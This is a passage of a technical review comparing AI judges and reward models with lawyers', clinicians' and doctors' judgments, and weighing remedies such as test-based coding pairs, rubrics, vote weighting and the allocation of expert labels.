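In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) compared AI scores with lawyers' scores for answers to questions about contracts. The team works for the legal AI company Robin AI and Amazon Web Services. On Robin AI's data, two off-the-shelf methods for scoring relevance had almost no correlation with the lawyers' scores (0.00 and 0.05). Both methods tended to give every answer a nearly perfect score.

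The team's own method splits an answer into separate points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and lists what the answer should have mentioned. In one example about payment terms, an answer made two correct points and one irrelevant point, and did not mention that late payment could lead to services being suspended. By the method's formulas, this answer scores 100% for correctness but 67% for relevance, because the relevance score accounts for irrelevant and missing points.

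Scoring answers this way raised the correlation with the lawyers' scores to 0.37, a clear improvement, but that still accounts for only about 14% of the variation in those scores. The attention to omissions seems especially important for reward models, because a pairwise comparison doesn't reveal a missing warning when both answers leave it out.

*Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (Aftahee, Farhad and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 50 questions from a Facebook group where lawyers advise the Bangladeshi public, rather than on specialist work such as contract review. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and professional lawyers scored the answers out of five.

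The lawyers and the AI judge both ranked Llama 3 70B last. The lawyers ranked GPT-4.1 mini first, with 4.25 to Gemini 2.0 Flash's 3.96, while the AI judge ranked Gemini first, with 3.77 to GPT-4.1 mini's 3.61. The lawyers' preference was statistically significant in one of two tests, but the AI judge's was small enough to be due to chance.

Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured a chatbot from its own family, although Huang and colleagues found no sign that judges in their benchmark overrated their own answers. The largest disagreement in the Bengali study was about clarity. Lawyers found GPT-4.1 mini much clearer than Gemini 2.0 Flash but only slightly more accurate. The apparent failure to judge the law may therefore be partly a difference of opinion about how to explain it. The comparison also uses average scores, which can't show how often the AI judge would choose the better answer to a particular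 question.

### What clinicians' votes measure

The largest medical study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), examines expert votes rather than reward models trained on them. It analyses 26,804 votes from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians compare AI answers without knowing which model wrote them. The votes came from more than 700 clinicians and covered 13 language models.

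Clinicians on the platform also rate answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. A negative rating means a clinically meaningful failure. The table shows six of the models, with preference scores calculated using the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
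| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

GPT-OSS had the highest preference score, but 18% of its harmlessness ratings were failures. By the Bradley-Terry formula, clinicians would prefer it to DeepSeek Chat about 60% of the time, even though its failure rate was more than three times as high. Across all 12 models in the full table, preference scores and harmlessness failures have a correlation of about −0.06, so they are practically unrelated. (A chart in the paper gives −0.61, which doesn't match the table.)

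However, the models didn't all answer the same cases. Those that accept images received more of the difficult image-based cases, which raised their failure rates. The figures therefore can't show which model is safest, and they are weak evidence about how preference relates to safety.

A subset of 5,168 comparisons avoids this problem because the same clinician voted and rated both answers.

| Criterion | Preferred answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Preferred answer rated lower |
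|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

These results are less alarming than the paper's title. When the two answers had different harmlessness ratings, clinicians preferred the safer one 93% of the time. In 42% of comparisons, they rated the answers equally harmless but still preferred one. A reward model can learn from those preferences that clinicians like longer or clearer answers, but not which answers are safer.

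Elhassan and colleagues also report that "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) predict the votes slightly better than ratings of harmlessness and accuracy do. The scores are 0.59 and 0.55, on a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing. All the features together score only 0.73, so the two groups must overlap a lot. Completeness is also an odd choice of surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

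### Why more votes wouldn't be enough

A vote records which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough. Suppose a clinician rates two answers −1 and −2 for harmlessness and votes for the first. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss gets the same label it would get if the answers were rated +2 and +1. More votes would make the estimated gaps between answers more precise, but they wouldn't show that both answers in the first pair were dangerous. The clinicians' ratings do show this, so a developer paying for expert time has good reason to collect ratings as well.

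This limitation matters most where bad answers are common. In MOOVE, answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy 38% of the time in pathology, 3.6% in reproductive health and 0.5% in endocrinology. If failures were independent, both answers would be bad in about 15% of pathology pairs. The true share is probably higher, because when one model fails on a case, another is likely to fail on it too.

The highest failure rate, 90%, was for models reading images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Another table in the paper gives rates of 35–53% for individual models on ECGs, so the exact number is doubtful.

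Specialties also differed in the length and difficulty of their cases, so the rates don't show which fields AI understands best. The rates describe only the answers chatbots wrote, and a reward model could rank bad answers in the right order or fail to do so for good ones.

Elhassan and colleagues tried to make the ranking safer by reversing any vote that contradicted the clinician's own harmlessness or accuracy ratings. This changed the order of the models. But in the subset above, it could affect at most about 6% of the votes, and it doesn't help when both answers in a pair are equally unsafe.

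### Ranking answers about medical images

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges directly on 1,026 cases, each with a medical image, a question and two AI-written answers. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six criteria, including accuracy, relevance and creativity. The team then had 32 models that accept images make the same comparisons.

OpenAI's o1 did best, agreeing with the doctors 68.9% of the time, followed by Qwen2-VL-72B at 65.3%. Five medical models scored between 51% and 58%, not far above guessing. All the models date from 2023 to 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

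The weak results of the medical models resemble those of LegalOne-8B on legal writing. Training a model to answer questions in a field doesn't necessarily make it good at choosing between other models' answers. For the same reason, even a system that diagnosed difficult cases better than physicians might not be a good reward model for medical advice, and its ability to rank answers would need to be tested separately.

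The doctors' labels are hard to assess. When three people choose between two options, at least two must agree, so the two-out-of-three agreement that Ding and colleagues stress in their recheck of 84 uncertain cases is uninformative. It is more informative that all three doctors agreed on most of the criteria. The benchmark also reports results for 13 parts of the body, with at most 80 cases each. The margin of error is about ±10 points, so most of the differences between body parts mean little.

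Training on medical material again gave limited gains. For each of 10,000 medical image questions, the team labelled an answer from Qwen2-VL-72B as better than one from the 2-billion-parameter version, and no doctor checked the labels. DPO training on these pairs raised the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B from 52.2% to 54.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. Training it to imitate the larger model's answers gave slightly higher accuracy, 57.5%. These results don't show how well training on 10,000 judgments by doctors would have worked.

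### Housing, benefits and elections

None of these benchmarks has a section on elections or welfare benefits, and the closest evidence comes from law. In the Chinese benchmark, about 100 of the 1,331 pairs come from question-answering tasks on court procedure, legal policy and regulations, which may resemble questions the public would ask. Of the 250 questions in the Bengali collection, 15 are on administrative law, a category that includes citizenship and government services. If the 50 questions that lawyers scored had the same mix, only three would be in this category.

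In a larger test, Franzone and colleagues gave their models 500 yes-or-no questions about US housing law, each with the relevant statute. Before training, Ministral-8B almost always chose "Yes". It was right on every question whose correct answer was "Yes" and on 0.3% of those whose correct answer was "No". After training on the general and Australian pairs, those figures were 61% and 74%.

This is real progress for a model that had been ignoring the statute, and it happened without any feedback on US housing law. But the two figures average only 67%, which is poor for a judge that was given the relevant law. Two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points from the same kind of training and stayed at about 53–55%. On 117 US bar exam questions, Ministral-8B improved by 4 points, well within the margin of error.

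Questions about benefits and elections often have a definite answer that depends on the place and the date. If two answers give different deadlines for registering to vote, a judge without the local rules can't reliably pick the correct one, even if it writes well, and neither can most users. An official source would give the correct deadline, so reference answers should help at least as much here as they did in Chinese law.

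Old feedback could also be harmful in these subjects. If a deadline changes, last year's ratings may teach a reward model to prefer an answer that is now wrong, and more ratings from the same period would strengthen that preference. This is a prediction based on how such rules work, and the legal tests described here don't measure it.

### Cooking, repairs and parenting

The evidence on everyday advice is even thinner. The evidence on cooking comes mainly from Karouzos and colleagues' test of engineering-trained chatbots, in which a language model did the judging. The only evidence on home repairs is Jung and colleagues' ranking of chatbots. None of the studies discussed here tests reward models on parenting advice.

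Expertise also means something different in these subjects, because a cook can find out whether a recipe works and a homeowner can see whether the tap still drips. But people usually rate an answer before they have tried it, so a service could have thousands of cooking ratings that show little about which recipes work. Ratings from people who had followed the advice would be more useful, even if there were far fewer.

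Some parenting questions depend on values, so two experienced parents may disagree about an answer on bedtime routines without either being wrong. Other questions have factual answers. Honey, for example, is unsafe for a six-month-old because it can cause botulism. A useful test would score the two kinds of question separately, since a reward model could match most parents' preferences and still score unsafe advice highly.

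## Trials of remedies and what they reveal about the cause

A developer whose reward model does badly on law or medicine can collect more labels in that field, give existing labels more weight, score answers against written criteria, or use a different judge. Each remedy also tests an explanation for the weakness. If several thousand more labeled pairs of legal answers fix the weakness, scarce feedback was probably part of the cause. If they don't, but a better base model does, the reward model probably lacked legal knowledge.

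Remedies rarely change only the amount of data in a domain. The new data usually comes from experts or automatic checks, so it is also cleaner, and either the quantity or the quality could explain an improvement.

### Coding pairs from test cases

Coding gets plenty of feedback, since about 30% of LMArena's prompts concern software and AI. Yet Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *ACECODER* that general reward models were poor at picking out working programs. A person who votes after reading two programs may not notice which one fails, so the team built preference pairs by running the programs.

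The training data for AceCode-RM, a scalar reward model, began as about 124,000 programming questions. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one and proposed around 20 test cases. Many of these tests were wrong, so a stronger coding model wrote a solution to each question, and the researchers dropped every test that its solution failed. They also dropped questions with fewer than five tests left, leaving 87,149. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then wrote 16 programs per question. Two programs became a pair if the better one passed more than 80% of the tests and led the other by more than 40 percentage points. The researchers trained AceCode-RM on about 300,000 of these pairs.

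To test it, they had Llama 3.1 8B write 16 programs for each problem in four coding benchmarks and had a reward model choose one. Llama's default output, produced by taking the most likely word at each step, averaged 40.9. The programs chosen by three general reward models averaged 37.3, 41.1 and 42.5, and those chosen by AceCode-RM averaged 47.7. The default output is a demanding baseline, because a randomly sampled program averages only 30.6 or 36.4, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. All three general reward models beat both of those averages, so they could judge code to some extent.

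Another experiment complicates this apparent success for domain data. AceCode-RM starts from Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on far more code than Llama. The team also applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B, the base of one of the general reward models.

| Base model | General feedback | Coding pairs from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | not tested | 47.7 |

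On the Llama base, adding the coding pairs raised the score by half a point. Changing the base to Qwen2.5-Coder added 6.1 points. Missing knowledge of code therefore explains the weak results better than missing feedback does, at least for Llama. There is no result for Qwen2.5-Coder with general feedback alone, so we can't tell whether it needed the coding pairs to do as well as it did.

Label quality also mattered. When the team skipped the step that removes bad tests, AceCode-RM's score fell from 47.7 to 45.2. The tests could also be a better reward in reinforcement learning than the model trained on them. For the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, training with the tests gave an average of 52.3, compared with 49.1 with AceCode-RM.

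### Physicians' preferences

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 103,575 rated queries in Chatbot Arena and HelpSteer3 data. GPT-5.1 classified 7,034 of them (6.8%) as medical. OpenAI estimates that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care, so medicine doesn't seem to be short of ratings relative to its use. The two definitions may differ, since *ClinAlign* includes insurance questions and medical translation among its medical tasks.

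The quality of the ratings is a bigger concern. Three physicians relabelled each pair of answers, and all three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. On the rest, two of the three agreed, so two physicians agreed with each other about 70% of the time on average (55.2 + 44.8 ÷ 3). Physicians matched the original user labels only 60–64% of the time.

If each pair has one better answer and people make mistakes independently, these figures imply that a physician is right about 82% of the time and a user 66–72%. The majority of five users would then be about as reliable as one physician, and ordinary votes would be a cheap substitute. But users probably share many mistakes, such as trusting a confident answer, and a majority vote doesn't correct those.

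The team then turned the physicians' majority preferences into rubrics. They gave GPT-5.1 each question with both answers and the preferred one marked, and it drafted 7 to 20 criteria. One physician suggested corrections and a second checked them. The team used the rubrics to train a chatbot, Qwen3-4B, with another language model checking which criteria each answer met. The experiment therefore measures how the feedback affects a chatbot's answers and doesn't test a reward model on held-out preferences.

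| Training | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Medical safety and ethics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 | 13.2 |
| Draft rubrics | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 | 50.5 |
| Doctor-edited rubrics | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 | 55.3 |
| Rubrics from general principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 | 51.0 |
| The same, with more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 | 61.3 |

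On the hard questions, the draft rubrics account for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained with physician-edited ones. The physicians may still be necessary, because the drafts already drew on their preferences. The study doesn't include a version with rubrics drafted from the users' votes, which would have shown what the physicians' judgment added.

Training on medical questions raised the chatbot's creative writing scores from 13.2 to more than 50, which suggests that not all of its improvement was medical learning. It evidently learned something general, such as following instructions more thoroughly, or picked up a style that automatic judges score highly. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which gives a chatbot trained on rubrics an advantage.

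The last two rows of the table suggest a way to get more use from experts' time. The team worked with physicians to condense the finished rubrics into 119 principles, such as stating when someone should seek emergency care. A language model then applied the relevant principles to 16,872 new questions, and the score on hard questions rose to 27.2 without new rubrics from physicians.

The physicians' work cost $15,173 and took 632 hours, or 5.4 minutes per question, compared with about 25 minutes per pair in the Chinese legal benchmark. If the total covers the votes as well as the edits, each physician spent about a minute per step, which is very little time to check a medical answer.

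### A reward model for Turkish law

*Mecellem Models* (Uğur, Göksu and colleagues, 2026) describes Muhakim, a general reward model adapted to Turkish law. It starts from the Llama 3.1 8B version of Skywork V2, which scored 70.9% on the Chinese legal benchmark. Muhakim rates five qualities separately: references to statutes, legal accuracy, references to case law, language and depth. A small additional network uses the question to set a weight for each rating. The weights add up to 1, and the final score is the weighted sum. References to statutes can therefore count for more when the question is about a regulation than when it is about precedent.

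A direct test of whether legal data improves a general reward model would compare both Muhakim and the original Skywork model with lawyers' choices, but the paper's main results don't include that comparison. The team instead used Muhakim to judge how language models with and without extra training on Turkish legal texts answered 116 legal questions. When the models saw only the first 5 to 20 tokens of a reference text, those with the extra training scored higher on all five qualities. With 100 tokens, the larger of the two original models was slightly ahead of its version with legal training.

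These results rely on Muhakim's scores being right, so they can't also be evidence that the scores are right. A reward model that simply rewarded legal vocabulary and frequent citations could produce much the same pattern.

### Weighting individual votes

Importance weights are the same for every pair in a domain, so they magnify bad labels along with good ones. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) instead learn a weight for each vote. They train a reward model on the votes, measure its loss on a smaller set of trusted pairs from the target domain, and calculate how that loss would change if each vote counted slightly more. They then raise the weights of votes that would reduce the loss, lower the others, possibly to zero, and repeat the process.

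One experiment trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 Arena votes, using as its target 6,796 pairs about science, mathematics and code that had been labelled by qualified people or automatic checks. On another 6,796 such pairs, the model trained on weighted votes had a loss of 0.578, 15% lower than that of a model trained on unweighted votes. The best method that only discarded unhelpful votes had a loss of 0.619.

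These figures put the unweighted loss at about 0.68. A model that always gave each answer a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.693, so by this measure, ordinary training on all those votes hardly beat guessing. The trained model's accuracy may have been better than the loss suggests, because misplaced confidence also raises the loss.

The weighting added no votes, so a shortage of votes can't fully explain the poor result without it. Many of the votes must have been irrelevant or misleading for this target, which fits the mistakes that LMArena's voters made in mathematics. But the method needs separate trusted labels to guide the weights, and a developer with only 200 legal pairs would have far fewer than the 6,796 used here. *Data Optimization for LLMs*, a 2026 survey, also warns that poorly calibrated weights can make training unstable or overemphasise narrow patterns.

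### Training for the worst case

Another approach needs no trusted target set. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, train a reward model to do well on the worst mix of examples within a set distance of the original mix. At each step, the procedure shifts weight to the pairs with the highest loss in a small batch. For example, if a batch has ten pairs, each with 10% of the weight, and the procedure may move 20%, it takes all the weight from the two pairs with the lowest loss and gives it to the pair with the highest, which then has 30%.

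The team trained reward models on a general collection of preference data and tested them on two other datasets. Average accuracy rose, with a marked gain on reasoning. This suggests that ordinary training had underused some helpful examples in the existing data.

However, a pair can have a high loss because it is rare, hard to judge or wrongly labelled. The procedure treats all three cases alike, so in a noisy dataset it may put more weight on wrongly labelled pairs. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead protects training against unreliable labels, partly by penalising overconfidence where the preference is weak, but it doesn't try to correct the mix of tasks.

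If the developer knows which domain each pair belongs to, training can target the weakest domain directly. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that minimising the worst group's loss can harm average performance, and offers a compromise:

loss = (1 − χ) × average loss + χ × highest loss in any group.

Training minimizes the average loss when χ is 0 and the worst group's loss when χ is 1. Suppose there are three equally weighted domains, and an adjustment lowers the loss on law, the worst of them, by 0.05 but raises the loss on coding and writing by 0.03 each. The average loss rises by about 0.003, so the adjustment makes the training objective worse at χ = 0 but improves it at any χ above about 0.06.

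The cause of the weakness determines whether this trade is worthwhile. If law has the highest loss because its pairs are scarce, extra weight may help. If the loss is high because lawyers disagree, it will stay high however well the model learns, and the extra weight will keep reducing accuracy in other domains for little or no gain in law.

### Adaptive weights

In *SPARD*, Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adjust weights throughout training, though they train a chatbot instead of a reward model. A language model scores each answer on eight criteria, such as correctness and fluency. Criteria gain weight when their scores are rising steadily. The method then gives more weight to the task category that best separates good answers from bad ones on those criteria. The four categories are code, knowledge questions, text transformation and creative writing.

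The table compares this method with fixed, equal weights for two sizes of Qwen2.5.

| Test | 7B, equal | 7B, SPARD | 32B, equal | 32B, SPARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 73.8 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| Science questions | 35.4 | 38.4 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| Code | 40.0 | 41.8 | 56.3 | 55.8 |
| Creative writing | 50.9 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 60.8 |
| Multi-turn chat | 79.8 | 81.4 | 85.3 | 86.0 |

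The smaller model improved on all five tests, and its lowest score, on a set of hard writing prompts, rose from 14.4 to 15.6. The only drop was 0.2 points on a test of realistic chat. The larger model lost about a point on following instructions and half a point on code. All these differences are small. The 3-point gain on science questions, for example, is six more correct answers out of 198.

SPARD also isn't designed to help domains with few examples. It gives more weight to whatever is improving fastest, so a domain that improves slowly because it has few examples could lose weight. In these experiments, knowledge questions and creative writing gained weight later in training, but the method doesn't guarantee any domain a minimum weight.

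### What a rubric adds to a vote

Unlike a vote, a rubric records what makes an answer good. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote rubrics for 600 finance tasks and 500 legal ones. Each rubric has 10 to 30 criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or irrelevant content. Other experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

A hypothetical rubric for answers to a tenant who has received an eviction notice awards 10 points for the correct deadline to respond, 6 for explaining how to respond and 3 for plain language, and deducts 8 for advising the tenant to ignore the notice. A clear answer that explains the procedure but omits the deadline gets 9 of 19 points, or 47%. A clumsier answer that includes both the deadline and the procedure gets 16, or 84%, though a voter might well prefer the first. Scoring with the rubric would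 also reveal the omission if every answer left out the deadline.

Rubrics also make it easier to locate a weakness. When Akyürek and colleagues grouped similar criteria, GPT-5 scored 0.64 on a cluster about international corporate tax and Grok 4 scored only 0.16, a gap that an average score for law would largely hide.

A language model judge can apply these rubrics about as consistently as people can. Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark* reports that its judge agreed with experts 80.2% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 79.6% of the time. The paper's table uses two other measures, and the results are mixed. The judge is slightly ahead on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0.603 against 0.589), and slightly behind on macro F1, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria (0.801 against 0.813).

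Experts had already written down what a correct answer contains, so the judge only had to check whether it was there. In this respect a rubric works like the reference answers that improved legal judging. The result therefore doesn't mean that the judge has as much legal knowledge as a lawyer. The 79.6% agreement between two experts means they disagreed on about a fifth of the yes-or-no decisions, even though the criteria were meant to be objective.

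Rubrics leave out whatever their writers didn't think of, so an answer can meet every criterion and still be badly organised or contain an error. Rubrics also suit some tasks better than others, because it is easier to write down what a correct answer about a filing deadline needs than what makes a story moving. Someone also has to decide how much weight each criterion gets, so people with different values disagree about the weights instead of voting for different answers.

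How a judge combines the criteria also matters. In Zhi and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.5 across seven benchmarks after training with a reward that averaged separate scores for each criterion. When the judge instead gave one overall score based on all the criteria, the trained model averaged 45.6, slightly below the untrained model's 46.1. Training with a general scalar reward model gave 47.1, but that reward model was far smaller than the language model that scored the criteria, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a rubric.

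### Merging models and consulting a stronger judge

Developers can also train several reward models from the same starting point and average their parameters. Mandal and colleagues cite earlier work in which the averaged model did better on unfamiliar data than the combined predictions of separate models, although they also argue that merging fails under even mild shifts. Averaging can cancel out quirks that differ between models, but it can't supply legal knowledge that none of them has. Merging a reward model with a language model trained on law might supply it. The AceCoder results make this plausible because the base model's knowledge mattered more there than the preference pairs.

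A stronger judge can help, but the gains level off. Lyu and colleagues measured how often Qwen3 models of different sizes agreed with GPT-4.1 on whether an answer met a medical criterion. Agreement rose from 76.4% with 4 billion parameters to 87.6% with 32 billion, but only to 87.9% with 235 billion. The largest judge would therefore have cost much more for almost no benefit. A judge's labels can also supplement human ones. Driss and colleagues found that a weighted mixture of Arena votes and labels from Gemini 3 Flash gave better results than either source alone.

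To save money, a developer could consult the stronger judge, or a person, only when the reward model is uncertain. None of these studies tests this approach, but the gain would depend on how many pairs the model is uncertain about and how much more accurate the judge or person is on them. In the invented example used to explain calibration error, the model was right on 67 of 100 pairs. It was less than 65% confident on 40 of the 100 pairs and got 22 of those right. If experts judged these 40 pairs instead and were right 90% of the time, the total would rise from 67 to 81.

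Sending 40 random pairs to the experts would raise the number of correct answers to about 76, so choosing pairs by the model's confidence adds 5 correct answers without more expert judgments. This advantage disappears if the model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Even in the example, the experts never see the 6 pairs on which the model is highly confident but wrong.

### Where to spend 1,000 expert labels

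Suppose the developer from the earlier worked example can afford 1,000 new expert labels. The benefit of adding them to a domain depends on how much accuracy there would improve, how much the domain counts in the target mix, and whether more labels can fix its errors at all. Law may therefore not be the best choice, even though it has the fewest pairs.

The table uses the earlier error model with b = 0.5, so the gap between accuracy and its ceiling is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. The ceilings are assumed, and law's is low because the base model in this example doesn't know enough local law. Each row shows the result of using all 1,000 labels for that domain.

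| Domain | Pairs now | Target share | Accuracy now | Ceiling | Accuracy afterwards | Gain on target mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5,000 | 20% | 85% | 90% | 85.4% | 0.1 points |
| Writing | 3,000 | 30% | 78% | 82% | 78.5% | 0.2 points |
| Roleplay | 1,500 | 10% | 75% | 80% | 76.1% | 0.1 points |
| Medicine | 300 | 25% | 66% | 80% | 73.3% | 1.8 points |
| Law | 200 | 15% | 64% | 72% | 68.7% | 0.7 points |

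Accuracy in medicine starts 14 points below its ceiling. With 1,300 pairs instead of 300, the gap shrinks to 14 × √(300 ÷ 1,300), or 6.7 points. Accuracy therefore rises by 7.3 points, and a quarter of that is 1.8 points.

Adding data in medicine improves accuracy on the target mix more than adding it in law, even though law has fewer pairs and lower accuracy. Law's low ceiling is only part of the reason. If law's ceiling were also 80%, accuracy on law would rise by 9.5 points, more than in medicine, but the gain on the target mix would still be smaller, at 1.4 points, because law has less weight in the mix. Medicine also has the larger gain if each doubling of the data adds only about one point, as older measurements suggest. In that case, the gain on the target mix is 0.5 points for medicine and 0.4 for law.

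The developer can also split the labels between domains. Each extra label helps less than the one before, so under the table's assumptions the best split is about 750 labels for medicine and 250 for law, which gains 2.0 points.

Collecting new labels in a common domain can also be the better choice. The table assumes that new writing labels are like the old ones, but the existing votes might mostly reflect length and grammar. If 1,000 careful comparisons by editors raised accuracy on writing by 4 points, accuracy on the target mix would rise by 1.2 points. That is more than the 0.7 points for law, even though writing already has 15 times as many pairs.

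The accuracy ceilings are the hardest part to estimate. Training on half the existing pairs and then on all of them would show whether accuracy is still rising. If giving the reward model a reference answer improves accuracy much more than adding pairs does, the money may be better spent on a better base model or access to the relevant rules.

The developer also has to set aside some of the labels for testing. With 200 medical test pairs, the margin of error is about ±7 points, nearly as large as the improvement the developer expects from the whole budget.
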